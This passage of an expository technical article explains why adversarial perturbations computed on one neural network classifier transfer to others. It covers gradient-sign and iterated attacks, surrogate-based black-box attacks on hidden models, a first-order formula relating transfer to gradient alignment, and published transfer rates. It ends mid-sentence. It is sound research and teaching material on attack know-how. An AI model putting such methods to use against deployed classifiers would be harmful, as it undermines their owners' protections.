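# Whether gradients transfer between neural network models, and what governs transferability

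## What it means for a gradient to transfer

Adversarial transferability is the tendency of an input altered to mislead one machine learning model to mislead other models too, even those with a different design and different training data. The alterations are often too small for a person to notice. Most methods for finding them use gradients. An attacker calculates how one model's error responds to changes in the input, then changes the input in the direction that increases the error. If the altered input also misleads a second model, the first model's gradient contained usable information about the second, whose internals the attacker may never have seen. Researchers first reported this for neural networks in 2013, and a rival explanation appeared a year later.

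### The input gradient

A classifier is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, to one of $k$ classes. A neural network classifier computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable one. Its loss $L(x, y; w)$ is a number that measures how badly the network with weights $w$ does on input $x$ when the true class is $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class.

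The loss depends on both the weights and the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training uses the weight gradient, $\nabla_w L$, and moves the weights against it to reduce the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. Only the input gradient can be compared directly between two models. A network with a hundred hidden units and one with a thousand have weight vectors of different lengths, but both accept the same image, so their input gradients are vectors in the same space.

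The loss surface is the loss as a function of the input, with the weights fixed. The surface is smoother when the input gradient changes more slowly as the input changes. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's prediction switches from one class to another.

### From a gradient to an attack

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. This limit is the perturbation budget, stated here in the maximum norm, $\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$; the Euclidean norm is the other common choice. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation $\eta$ adds about $\eta \cdot \nabla_x L$ to it. That sum is largest when every pixel moves by its full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its own gradient entry:

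$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this one-step attack as the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It requires only one gradient computation. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a maxout network (one built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

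One long step is only as good as the linear approximation over the whole distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many short steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\}$$

Clipping keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they used a step size $\alpha$ of 1, and 20 steps for a budget of 16. A similar attack, projected gradient descent, adds random starting points and projects onto the region the budget allows instead of clipping. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used attack that needs only gradients.

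Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which raise the loss for the true class and accept any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks a class $y'$ and lowers the loss for that class, so $y'$ replaces $y$ and a minus sign replaces the plus. The target class is unrelated to the target model, defined below. Kurakin and colleagues wanted a targeted attack because ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class the network rated least likely.

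Any of these attacks can fail, even on the model that supplied the gradient. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the one-step attack halved the accuracy of Inception v3, an image classifier, at a budget of 2, but reduced it little further until the budget passed 32. The iterated attacks produced finer perturbations and caused more errors at moderate budgets.

### Surrogate and target

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters and gradients of the model under attack, called the target, and can apply these formulas directly. A black-box attacker lacks them, but can compute the perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the target. In the notation of *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), the attacker replaces the target's weights $w$ with the surrogate's weights $\hat{w}$.

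Definitions of "black-box" vary. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) use the term for an attacker who can observe only the target's outputs. Demontis and colleagues use it for an attacker who cannot observe even the outputs, and has only knowledge of the input format and a separate sample of similar data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a black-box attacker as one with query access at most, and uses "gray-box" for cases between black-box and white-box. Its gray-box examples include an attacker who knows the feature representation and has data distributed like the training data, so by NIST's standard the setting of Demontis and colleagues is closer to gray-box. These differences matter when comparing published transfer rates, because a surrogate trained on the target's outputs may well imitate it better than one trained on independent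 data.

### Aligned gradients, higher loss, a different answer

Saying that a gradient "transfers" from a surrogate model to a target model can mean one of three things. The first is gradient alignment, which means that the two models' input gradients at $x$ point in similar directions, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The second is that a perturbation made on the surrogate raises the target's loss, and the third is that it changes the target's answer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) use the third definition in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They count the inputs for which $f'(x) \ne f'(x + \delta)$, where $f'$ is the target and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The transfer rate is slightly stricter because it considers only inputs that the target originally got right, and measures the share it gets wrong after the perturbation.

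A model's loss can change without its answer changing. In a toy example, two linear classifiers each compute a score $s$ from two input features. Each answers "positive" when $s > 0$ and has loss $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$ on inputs whose true class is positive.

- Surrogate: $s = 3x_1 + x_2$
- Target: $s = x_1 + 3x_2$

At $x = (0.2, 0.4)$ the surrogate's score is 1.0 and the target's is 1.4, so both models are correct. The sign attack on the surrogate lowers both features by $\varepsilon$, which lowers each score by $4\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the surrogate's score falls to −0.2 and its answer flips. The target's score falls to 0.2 and its loss rises from 0.22 to 0.60, but its answer is still correct. The attack flips only the surrogate's answer when $\varepsilon$ is between 0.25 and 0.35, and flips both answers when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.35.

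The gradient alignment is 0.6 throughout this example, so alignment alone cannot determine whether the answer changes. It does not always determine whether the loss rises, either. For a target with $s = -x_1 + 2x_2$, the alignment is −0.14, yet the same perturbation still raises the loss. For $s = x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, the alignment is +0.14 and the loss falls. This happens because the sign operation discards the sizes of the gradient entries. Under a Euclidean budget, the best small step follows the source gradient itself, so to first order the target's loss rises exactly when the alignment is positive.

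### The first reports

Before the sign attack existed, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest perturbation of each image, in Euclidean norm, that would make the surrogate return a chosen wrong class. These perturbations stop just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary.

To test whether the perturbations depended on the training data, the team split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same architecture, while B had wider hidden layers. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. The table shows the share of perturbed test digits that each target network misclassified, first for the minimal perturbations, whose root-mean-square size per pixel was about 0.06, and then for the same perturbations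 scaled up to 0.1.

| Surrogate | Target | Minimal perturbation | Stretched to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same data) | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A (same data) | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C (other data) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C (other data) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A (other data) | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B (other data) | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | A, B or C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The minimal perturbations hardly transferred across the two halves of the data, with 5.9% only slightly above the noise figure. When stretched, they transferred much more often, while random noise of the same size still did almost nothing. As in the toy example, the direction was largely right for the target as well, but the step was too short to reach its boundary. Demontis and colleagues therefore have their attacks use the whole perturbation budget to produce the most confident error possible, and they call it widely acknowledged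 that high-confidence attacks transfer better.

The perturbation budget also explains an apparent conflict with later results. Papernot and colleagues trained five deep networks on disjoint sets of 10,000 digits and found that at least 49% of the adversarial examples made on one network misled each of the others. For logistic regression, the figure was above 94%. They used the one-step attack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, which moves most pixels by about 0.3, roughly five times the size of Szegedy and colleagues' minimal perturbations.

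Raw error rates can overstate transfer. In a separate comparison of six MNIST models, Szegedy and colleagues included a linear classifier under very heavy regularisation. Adversarial examples from four of the five other models produced error rates between 21% and 25% on it, but it misclassified 21.2% of the same images without any perturbation. The transfer rate therefore counts only inputs that the target classified correctly before they were perturbed.

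### The explanation from linearity

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs might form pockets of extremely low probability that still lie close to almost every ordinary input, as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. This would explain why a search finds them so easily, but it doesn't obviously explain why two networks would have their pockets in the same places.

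Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a simpler cause, which is that modern networks are nearly linear. In a single linear unit with weight vector $w$, adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input changes the activation by $w \cdot \eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ can exceed $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the activation increases most when $\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. If $w$ has $n$ entries of average magnitude $m$, this increase is $\varepsilon m n$. It grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed, so many invisible changes to a large image add up to a large effect. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions tend to cancel. On their account, modern networks behave linearly enough over short distances to have the same weakness, because their designers chose nearly linear components to make training easy.

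To transfer, then, a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the target's gradient and a large enough $\varepsilon$. A broad region of directions meets the first condition, so the models don't need to have small pockets of errors in the same places. When Goodfellow and colleagues traced the output of a maxout network along the attack direction, they found wrong answers over long unbroken ranges of $\varepsilon$. To explain why different models often give the *same* wrong answer, they hypothesized that networks trained on a task all resemble the linear classifier that one would fit to the same data.

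To test whether linear behaviour causes transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial examples made on a maxout network. When a plain linear (softmax) classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near stored points and is far from linear, the figure was 54.3%. The gap favours the hypothesis, but 54.3% is still a lot of agreement when there are nine wrong digits to choose from. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this agreement to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. It could equally be that a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0 to any model that has learned to read digits. The evidence roughly supports their claim, which was only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer.

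They also adversarially trained a maxout network, mixing perturbed inputs into its training data to make it robust. One-step examples from its own gradient then gave it an error rate of 17.9%, while examples from an ordinary network's gradient gave it 19.6%. If the loss surface were linear out to the edge of the perturbation budget, no perturbation of that size could do more damage than the one from the model's own gradient. The difference is small, but it suggests that the surface curves within the budget.

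How much a loss surface bends depends on the function a model has learned, so capacity must be distinguished from complexity. Capacity is the range of functions a model can fit, and it usually grows with width, depth and number of parameters. Complexity is how irregular the learned function is. Szegedy and colleagues illustrate the difference with three linear classifiers of identical capacity, trained with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. The average perturbations needed to make them misclassify every image were 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14, though the last model was also a much worse classifier. Low capacity alone does not protect a model, since the one-step attack at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

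Demontis and colleagues sketch why a surrogate's complexity might matter for transfer, plotting loss against a single input feature. For a complex surrogate, the curve is jagged, and an attack that climbs it gets stuck on a local peak. A model of the same type trained on different data has peaks elsewhere, so its loss at that input stays below the threshold at which its answer changes. For a simple surrogate, the curve rises steadily, and the attack ends at an input where the loss of both simple and complex targets is above the threshold. The sketch alone doesn't prove that transfer works this way.

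### Why it matters to someone who keeps weights private

A company that offers a classifier over the internet without releasing its weights prevents white-box attacks, but an attacker can still use a surrogate model. Papernot and colleagues sent inputs to a target classifier, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a surrogate on them. They also used this method against commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture or, in this version, have the owner's training set.

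How much protection a model gains from being kept secret therefore depends on the transfer rate, which varies widely. In a laboratory comparison on MNIST, Papernot and colleagues made adversarial examples on a logistic regression model and tested them on models trained with other techniques. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them, a decision tree 87.42%, a majority vote of five models 44.14%, and a deep network no more than 38.27%.

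## What a first-order analysis predicts

Demontis and colleagues used the linear approximation behind the sign attack to estimate how well perturbations transfer. A perturbation made on a surrogate raises the target's loss by roughly the product of the perturbation budget, the gradient alignment between the two models, and the size of the target's own input gradient. This helps explain why adversarial perturbations often transfer much better from model A to model B than from B to A.

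### From two gradients to one formula

Write $g = \nabla_x L(x, y; w)$ for the target's input gradient and $\hat{g} = \nabla_x L(x, y; \hat{w})$ for the surrogate's. Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the target's loss at the perturbed input $x + \eta$. They begin by replacing that loss with its linear approximation around $x$:

$$L(x + \eta, y; w) \approx L(x, y; w) + \eta \cdot g$$

The attacker doesn't know $g$, and so picks the $\eta$ that maximises $\eta \cdot \hat{g}$ subject to $\|\eta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. A dot product with a fixed vector is largest when the other vector points the same way, so the attacker spends the whole budget along the surrogate's gradient:

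$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \frac{\hat{g}}{\|\hat{g}\|_2}$$

Substituting this into the linear approximation gives the rise in the target's loss, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients:

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \, \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} = \varepsilon \cos\theta \, \|g\|_2$$

The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels, so a surrogate with a steep loss is no better for the attacker than one with a shallow loss if their gradients point in the same direction.

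In a white-box attack, $\hat{g}$ equals $g$, so the cosine is 1 and the rise is $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$. Since no cosine exceeds 1, this is an upper bound on the rise from any transferred perturbation, as long as the linear approximation holds. Gradient alignment is the fraction of the white-box rise that a transferred attack achieves. A transferred attack with budget $\varepsilon$ therefore produces the same rise as a white-box attack with budget $\varepsilon \cos\theta$.

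With other norms, the cosine gives way to a different ratio. Under a maximum-norm budget, the best perturbation on the surrogate is $\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g})$, and the target's loss rises by

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_i) \, g_i \le \varepsilon \|g\|_1$$

Here the surviving fraction is the share of the target's total absolute gradient on which the two models' gradients agree in sign, minus the share on which they disagree. If the budget instead limits the sum of all the changes, the attacker changes only the input feature where the surrogate's gradient is largest, and the bound becomes $\varepsilon$ times the target's largest gradient entry.

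How well an attack transfers can depend heavily on the choice of norm. The earlier pair of linear classifiers had scores $3x_1 + x_2$ for the surrogate and $x_1 + 3x_2$ for the target. Under a Euclidean budget, the transferred attack achieves 0.6 of the white-box effect. Under a maximum-norm budget it achieves all of it, since the signs agree on both features. When the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only $x_1$, to which the target is less sensitive, and the attack achieves a third of the effect. Most attacks in this literature use the maximum norm, so the cosines that researchers report alongside them are a proxy for the quantity that determines transfer in the linear analysis.

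### Gradient size, alignment and loss variance

Demontis and colleagues take two measurable quantities from the formula. Gradient size, $S$, is $\|g\|$ for the target, in the norm that matches the budget. Gradient alignment, $R$, is the cosine. Alignment is defined for a pair of models, so it can rank quite different surrogates against the same target. Gradient size is harder to compare, because multiplying a linear classifier's score by ten multiplies its gradient by ten without changing any of its predictions. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare $S$ only between models that come from the same learning algorithm. In their tests on handwritten digits, a weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to attack.

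They add a third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss when its training set is resampled:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[L(x, y; \hat{w}_D)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[L(x, y; \hat{w}_D)\right]^2$$

where $\hat{w}_D$ are the weights that the surrogate learns from training set $D$, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ averages over training sets drawn from the same source. In their experiments they estimated it from ten training sets.

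$V$ can't appear in the formula for $\Delta L$, because the formula takes one surrogate and one target as fixed and uses their gradients at a single input. Demontis and colleagues introduce $V$ to gauge a risk from their earlier sketch, that an attack on a jagged surrogate stops at a local peak the target doesn't share. The formula can't capture this risk either, because it approximates the loss as linear, and a linear loss has no local peaks.

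Using $V$ in this way is a plausible heuristic, not a derivation. $V$ tracks the level of the loss rather than its slope, which is what an attack follows. If resampling the training data shifted the whole loss surface up or down by a constant, $V$ would be large, but the attack would find the same perturbation every time.

### What a cosine of 0.2 is worth

For illustration, suppose the input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. Suppose also that the Euclidean budget is $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the target's gradient has length 4, and the gradient alignment is 0.2.

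| Direction of the perturbation | Cosine with the target's gradient | Change in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own gradient (white-box) | 1 | +2.0 |
| Surrogate's gradient (transferred) | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Random | about ±0.014 on average | about ±0.03 on average |

The transferred attack loses four fifths of its strength, so the attacker would need a perturbation five times as long to make up for it. It is still more than ten times as strong as a random perturbation of the same length, which is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

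A cosine of 0.2 is far more than chance would typically produce in a high-dimensional space, although the corresponding angle of 78 degrees looks like hardly any agreement in everyday geometry. The input space here has 3,072 axes, one for each input value. By Pythagoras, the squared cosines between a given direction and all these axes add up to 1. A random direction favours none of the axes, so each squared cosine averages 1/3,072, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.018. The same holds for the angle between a random direction and any fixed gradient. An alignment of 0.2 is therefore 11 times the typical chance value, and the probability that a random direction would reach it is below one in $10^{26}$. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the typical chance value falls to 0.0026.

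Real models produce cosines of this order. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, trained pairs of LeNets, a small type of convolutional network, on the MNIST digits and found a mean cosine of 0.209 between the two networks' gradients. With 784 pixels, chance would give about 0.036. (They differentiated the probability of the correct class instead of the cross-entropy loss, but the two gradients lie along the same line, so the cosine is the same.)

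The comparison with chance slightly overstates how significant the alignment is, because it assumes that an unrelated model's gradient could point in any direction. Image classifiers tend to respond much more to some parts of an image than to others. If both gradients lay within the same 300 of the 3,072 dimensions, chance alone would give a cosine of about 0.06, which is still well below an alignment of 0.2.

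### Why transfer can be lopsided

The angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but transfer rates often change when the models swap roles. In *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu and Zhu (2020) attacked six ImageNet classifiers from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families of convolutional network. The VGG models used batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations. The attacks started from 5,000 images that all the models they examined classified correctly, and took five steps with a perturbation budget of 15 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The table gives the percentage of perturbed images that each target misclassified.

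| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | vgg13_bn | vgg16_bn | resnet18 | resnet101 | densenet121 | densenet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vgg13_bn | – | 90.7 | 26.8 | 10.8 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| vgg16_bn | 91.1 | – | 26.1 | 11.1 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| resnet18 | 58.0 | 51.7 | – | 43.4 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| resnet101 | 41.6 | 40.0 | 57.2 | – | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| densenet121 | 58.7 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 50.7 | – | 73.6 |
| densenet161 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 78.5 | – |

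Perturbations made on densenet121 fooled vgg13_bn 58.7% of the time, while those made on vgg13_bn fooled densenet121 only 15.9% of the time. Wu and Zhu concluded that similarity of gradients or decision boundaries cannot explain this difference, because similarity between two models is the same in both directions.

Their argument applies to the cosine alone, but not to the formula, which also contains the size of the target's gradient. Swapping the roles of A and B leaves $\cos\theta$ unchanged and replaces $\|g_B\|$ with $\|g_A\|$. For any one image, the two rises in loss should therefore differ by the ratio of the two gradient sizes, however well the models align.

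But the table counts wrong answers rather than increases in loss, so the distance to the target's decision boundary also matters. For a linear target, a white-box attack succeeds when $\varepsilon$ exceeds the distance from the input to the boundary, and a transferred attack succeeds when $\varepsilon \cos\theta$ exceeds that distance. If two models' boundaries are at different distances from the input, attacks will transfer more easily to the model with the closer boundary, even though the cosine is the same in both directions.

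Demontis and colleagues published figures that can be used to check this. They trained linear support vector machines to tell 8s from 9s, some weakly regularised and some strongly, with separate training data for surrogates and targets. When the surrogate was weakly regularised and the target strongly regularised, the alignment was 0.35 and the target's error rate at $\varepsilon = 2$ was 11%. With the roles reversed, the alignment was 0.32 and the error rate was 80%.

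The errors differed sevenfold despite almost equal cosines because the weakly regularised machine's boundary is much closer to the data. A white-box attack with a budget of 1 made that machine misclassify 96% of the digits, against 19% for the strongly regularised one. The rule also roughly predicts the size of the error. At $\varepsilon = 5$, a transferred attack on the strongly regularised machine should have the same effect as a white-box attack with a budget of $5 \times 0.35 = 1.75$. The transferred attack produced an error of 72%, between the 19% and 79% produced by white-box budgets of 1 and 2. The formula would be exact here without the limits on pixel values, because the models are linear and Demontis and colleagues used a loss that is linear in the score.

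Deep networks are a harder case, and Wu and Zhu don't report the gradient sizes or distances to the boundary that would settle it for these targets. But with the models in the order their table shows, the figure below the diagonal is larger than its counterpart above it in all 15 pairs, and the same is true of their one-step attacks. If the asymmetry comes from how easy each target is to push over its boundary, the models should fall into a single ranking like this. Without such a ranking, there could easily be three models where A is easier to fool than B, B than C, and C than A.

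The same pattern would appear if some surrogates were better than others, so the VGG networks may be poor surrogates rather than easy targets. With densenet121 as a fixed target, success ranges from 15.9% to 78.5% depending on the surrogate. The target's gradient and boundary stay the same, so under the formula all of that spread must come from alignment. Wu and Zhu suspect that a surrogate's gradients transfer less well when its loss surface is rough.

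An earlier benchmark, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), casts doubt on the reading of VGG as a soft target. It tested attacks across all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet classifiers. Transfer was again asymmetric: perturbations from VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those from Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG-16. The paper also measured how large a white-box perturbation was needed to fool each model, and found that no model more accurate than VGG-16, including DenseNet-121, was also more robust. The VGG networks were the best surrogates in these tests, the opposite of Wu and Zhu's result. Su and colleagues used different attack settings and VGG networks without batch normalisation, but neither team isolated which difference mattered.

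Adam and colleagues tried to control gradient size directly. They trained pairs of LeNets from the same random initial weights but pushed the two networks towards input gradients of different sizes. The table shows the share of perturbed digits that transferred under an iterated attack with a very large budget.

| Gradient sizes of the two networks | Small-gradient surrogate, large-gradient target | Large-gradient surrogate, small-gradient target |
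|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1 and 1.0 | 83% | 56% |
| 0.1 and 3.0 | 78% | 28% |
| 0.1 and 7.0 | 77% | 14% |

The asymmetry is in the direction the formula predicts, and Adam and colleagues attribute it to gradient size. The individual columns fit the formula less well. In the right column, the target's gradient size stays at 0.1 and only the surrogate's changes, but the surrogate's gradient size cancels out of the formula and so should not affect transfer. In the left column, the target's gradient grows fourteenfold, yet transfer drops slightly. A falling cosine could explain both columns, by offsetting the gradient's growth on the left and acting alone on the right. These data can't show whether it does, because Adam and colleagues left the cosine out of this experiment on the ground that it affects both directions about equally.

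*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) offers some further support for the role of the target's gradient. In tests between locally trained models, perturbed images with larger input gradients on the target tended to transfer better, whichever attack or surrogate had produced them. But the paper measured these gradients on the perturbed images rather than the originals. Under cross-entropy, a model's gradient tends to be larger on inputs it gets wrong than on inputs it confidently gets right, so successful transfer may explain some of the association.

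*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) goes further and claims that transfer depends only on where each example lies relative to the two models' decision boundaries. An image that has crossed the surrogate's boundary transfers if it has also crossed the target's, regardless of how similar the boundaries are overall. This answers the symmetry objection, but it is also close to a restatement of what "transfer" means. Architecture, gradient size and smoothness can still explain why the boundaries lie where they do, and the paper grants that such properties shape them.

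### Where the linear approximation fails

After the linear term, the next term in the exact change in the target's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^\top H \eta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This term grows with the square of the budget $\varepsilon$, while the linear term grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Demontis and colleagues note that the linear approximation can hold for larger perturbations when the target is strongly regularised and its loss has little curvature.

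Wu and Zhu's experiment gives a rough idea of how much curvature matters at ordinary budgets. They ran a one-step sign attack alongside the five-step attack, with the same limit of 15. If the surrogate's gradient didn't change within the budget, both attacks would produce the same perturbed image and succeed equally often. From densenet121 to densenet161, the one-step attack succeeded 38.5% of the time and the five-step attack 73.6%. From vgg13_bn to resnet18, the extra steps lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 26.8%. Curvature on the surrogate can evidently help or harm transfer, and a formula based on one gradient can't predict which.

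In attacks with many steps, the two models' gradients may agree at the original image and diverge later. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) compares the gradients at each step of an iterated attack and finds that they may increasingly differ after the first few iterations. The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. The attack optimises the image against the surrogate, so the surrogate soon assigns the correct class a lower probability than the target does. A network's loss gradient depends on the probabilities it assigns, so this difference makes the gradients differ too, and the next step is even less suited to the target.

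Gradient alignment at the unperturbed image may be a weak predictor of which individual images an attack flips. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) tests eight surrogate–target pairs on ImageNet, using attacks that randomly resize the image before computing each gradient. Sign agreement between the two models' gradients at the unperturbed image was not significantly associated with flips in any pair, and the average correlation was 0.02. Agreement averaged over the whole attack path was significant in all eight pairs, with an average correlation of 0.22. The target's margin (how far ahead the correct class is), summed along the path, had a higher average correlation of 0.34. These correlations compare images within a pair, so alignment at the unperturbed image may still be useful for choosing between surrogates, which is how Demontis and colleagues use it.

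The linear formula can fail for a confident target even when the target's score is perfectly linear. Take the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$ from the earlier toy classifiers and suppose that the target's score $s$ is 10, where the slope of the loss is about −0.00005. If a perturbation lowers the score by 12, the formula predicts a rise in loss of about 0.0005. The score actually ends at −2, the loss rises to 2.1 and the answer changes. The loss had saturated, so its small gradient didn't mean the target was safe. Demontis and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking a loss of $-y f(x)$, where $y$ is +1 or −1 and $f(x)$ is the classifier's score, because its slope doesn't shrink as the score grows. Adam and colleagues point out that a model with small input gradients can look robust to simple gradient attacks without being so, and they recommend that anyone proposing a defence report the gradient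 size.

### Perturbed training data

The same derivation extends to poisoning, where the attacker adds altered examples to the training set in order to damage the model that someone else will train on it. The loss in question is now the loss on clean validation data, $L_{\text{val}}$, and a poisoning example $x_c$ affects it only through the weights that training produces. For a model at the minimum of its training loss $\mathcal{L}$, Demontis and colleagues obtain the gradient

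$$\nabla_{x_c} L_{\text{val}} = -(\nabla_{x_c} \nabla_w \mathcal{L}) \, (\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1} \, \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}$$

The first two factors and the minus sign give the shift in the learned weights when the poisoning example moves slightly, and the last factor gives the effect of that shift on the validation loss. With this gradient in place of $g$, and its surrogate counterpart in place of $\hat{g}$, the rise in loss is again budget times alignment times gradient size. Demontis and colleagues tested this with support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers as surrogates, but excluded neural networks because training them is not a convex problem. In some cases, poisoning examples made on a surrogate did more damage than examples made on the target itself, which the linear bound does not allow because no cosine exceeds 1. They attribute this to smoother surrogates,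 which can lead the attack to a better local optimum of the target's loss than the target's own gradient does.

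## Measured gradients and decision boundaries

Large image classifiers share adversarial examples even when their gradients are almost unrelated, which would be unexpected if transfer depended on gradient alignment. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. On 100 images that all five classified correctly, the average cosine between two networks' input gradients was 0.01 to 0.04, which the paper describes as almost orthogonal. Yet a perturbation along one network's gradient made each of the others misclassify at least 75% of the images.

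### What the cosines predict

Each entry in the table gives the percentage of perturbed images that the target misclassified, with the mean cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients in brackets. The attack moves each image one step along the surrogate's gradient, without taking its sign, and changes the pixels by a root-mean-square of about 23.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The last row gives the error rates under Gaussian noise of the same size.

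| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87 (0.04) | 87 (0.03) | 80 (0.02) | 88 (0.01) |
| ResNet-101 | 81 (0.04) | – | 89 (0.03) | 77 (0.02) | 87 (0.01) |
| ResNet-50 | 75 (0.03) | 81 (0.03) | – | 75 (0.02) | 86 (0.01) |
| VGG-16 | 80 (0.02) | 84 (0.02) | 85 (0.02) | – | 93 (0.02) |
| GoogLeNet | 75 (0.01) | 75 (0.01) | 83 (0.01) | 81 (0.02) | – |
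| Gaussian noise | 17 | 14 | 22 | 26 | 33 |

Noise causes far fewer errors, so a surrogate's gradient carries information about the target. But the size of the cosine seems at first to make little difference, since pairs with a cosine of 0.04 average 84% and pairs with 0.01 average 82%.

That comparison mixes targets that differ in how easily they err, as the noise row shows. A fairer test compares surrogates against one target, so that only the alignment varies in the linear formula. In each of the four columns where the cosine varies, a surrogate with the highest cosine has the highest success rate, and one with the lowest cosine has the lowest or joint lowest. This agrees with the formula, but the evidence is weak because the gaps are small for a sample of 100 images.

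Demontis and colleagues tested the link between gradient alignment and transfer directly. Alongside the support vector machines described earlier, they trained logistic classifiers, ridge classifiers and small neural networks on the same task, then averaged each surrogate–target pair's gradient alignment over unaltered test digits. In pairs with higher alignment, the perturbation made on the surrogate was more similar to the one a white-box attacker would make on the target, and the ratio of black-box to white-box error on the target was higher. Both correlations were statistically significant. The team found similar correlations when they attacked Android malware detectors and when they poisoned training data.

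The correlation with perturbation similarity is nearly automatic for linear models, because a Euclidean attack on a linear model moves along the gradient, which makes two perturbations about as similar as the two gradients. The error ratio is a stricter test because its definition doesn't involve gradients. But most of the classifiers were linear, and the neural networks had only two hidden layers of 50 units, so the correlation could be much weaker for large image networks. A correlation across pairs also doesn't show that alignment causes transfer. Adam and colleagues tested this by training models to have dissimilar gradients and checking whether attacks still transferred.

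### How a cosine of 0.02 can mislead a network

For one 224-by-224 colour image, the usual input size for these networks, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.0026. Averaged over 100 images, the typical value falls to about ±0.0003. The alignments that Liu and colleagues measured are therefore small but real.

The perturbations were also very long. A root-mean-square change of 23.5 at a cosine of 0.02 amounts to a change of about 0.47 along the target's own gradient. Liu and colleagues' white-box attack misled every network on every image with changes of about 1.2 to 1.6, without searching for the smallest change that would work. By the linear formula, the transferred attack was about a third as strong as one that always succeeded, so its frequent success is less surprising. When the team transferred the small white-box perturbations, other networks misclassified at most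 16% of the perturbed images.

It may still seem odd that several surrogates with nearly orthogonal gradients can all mislead the same target. A lemma by Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, shows how much room there is for this. Take a gradient $g$ in $d$ dimensions, and ask how many mutually orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with it. The answer is

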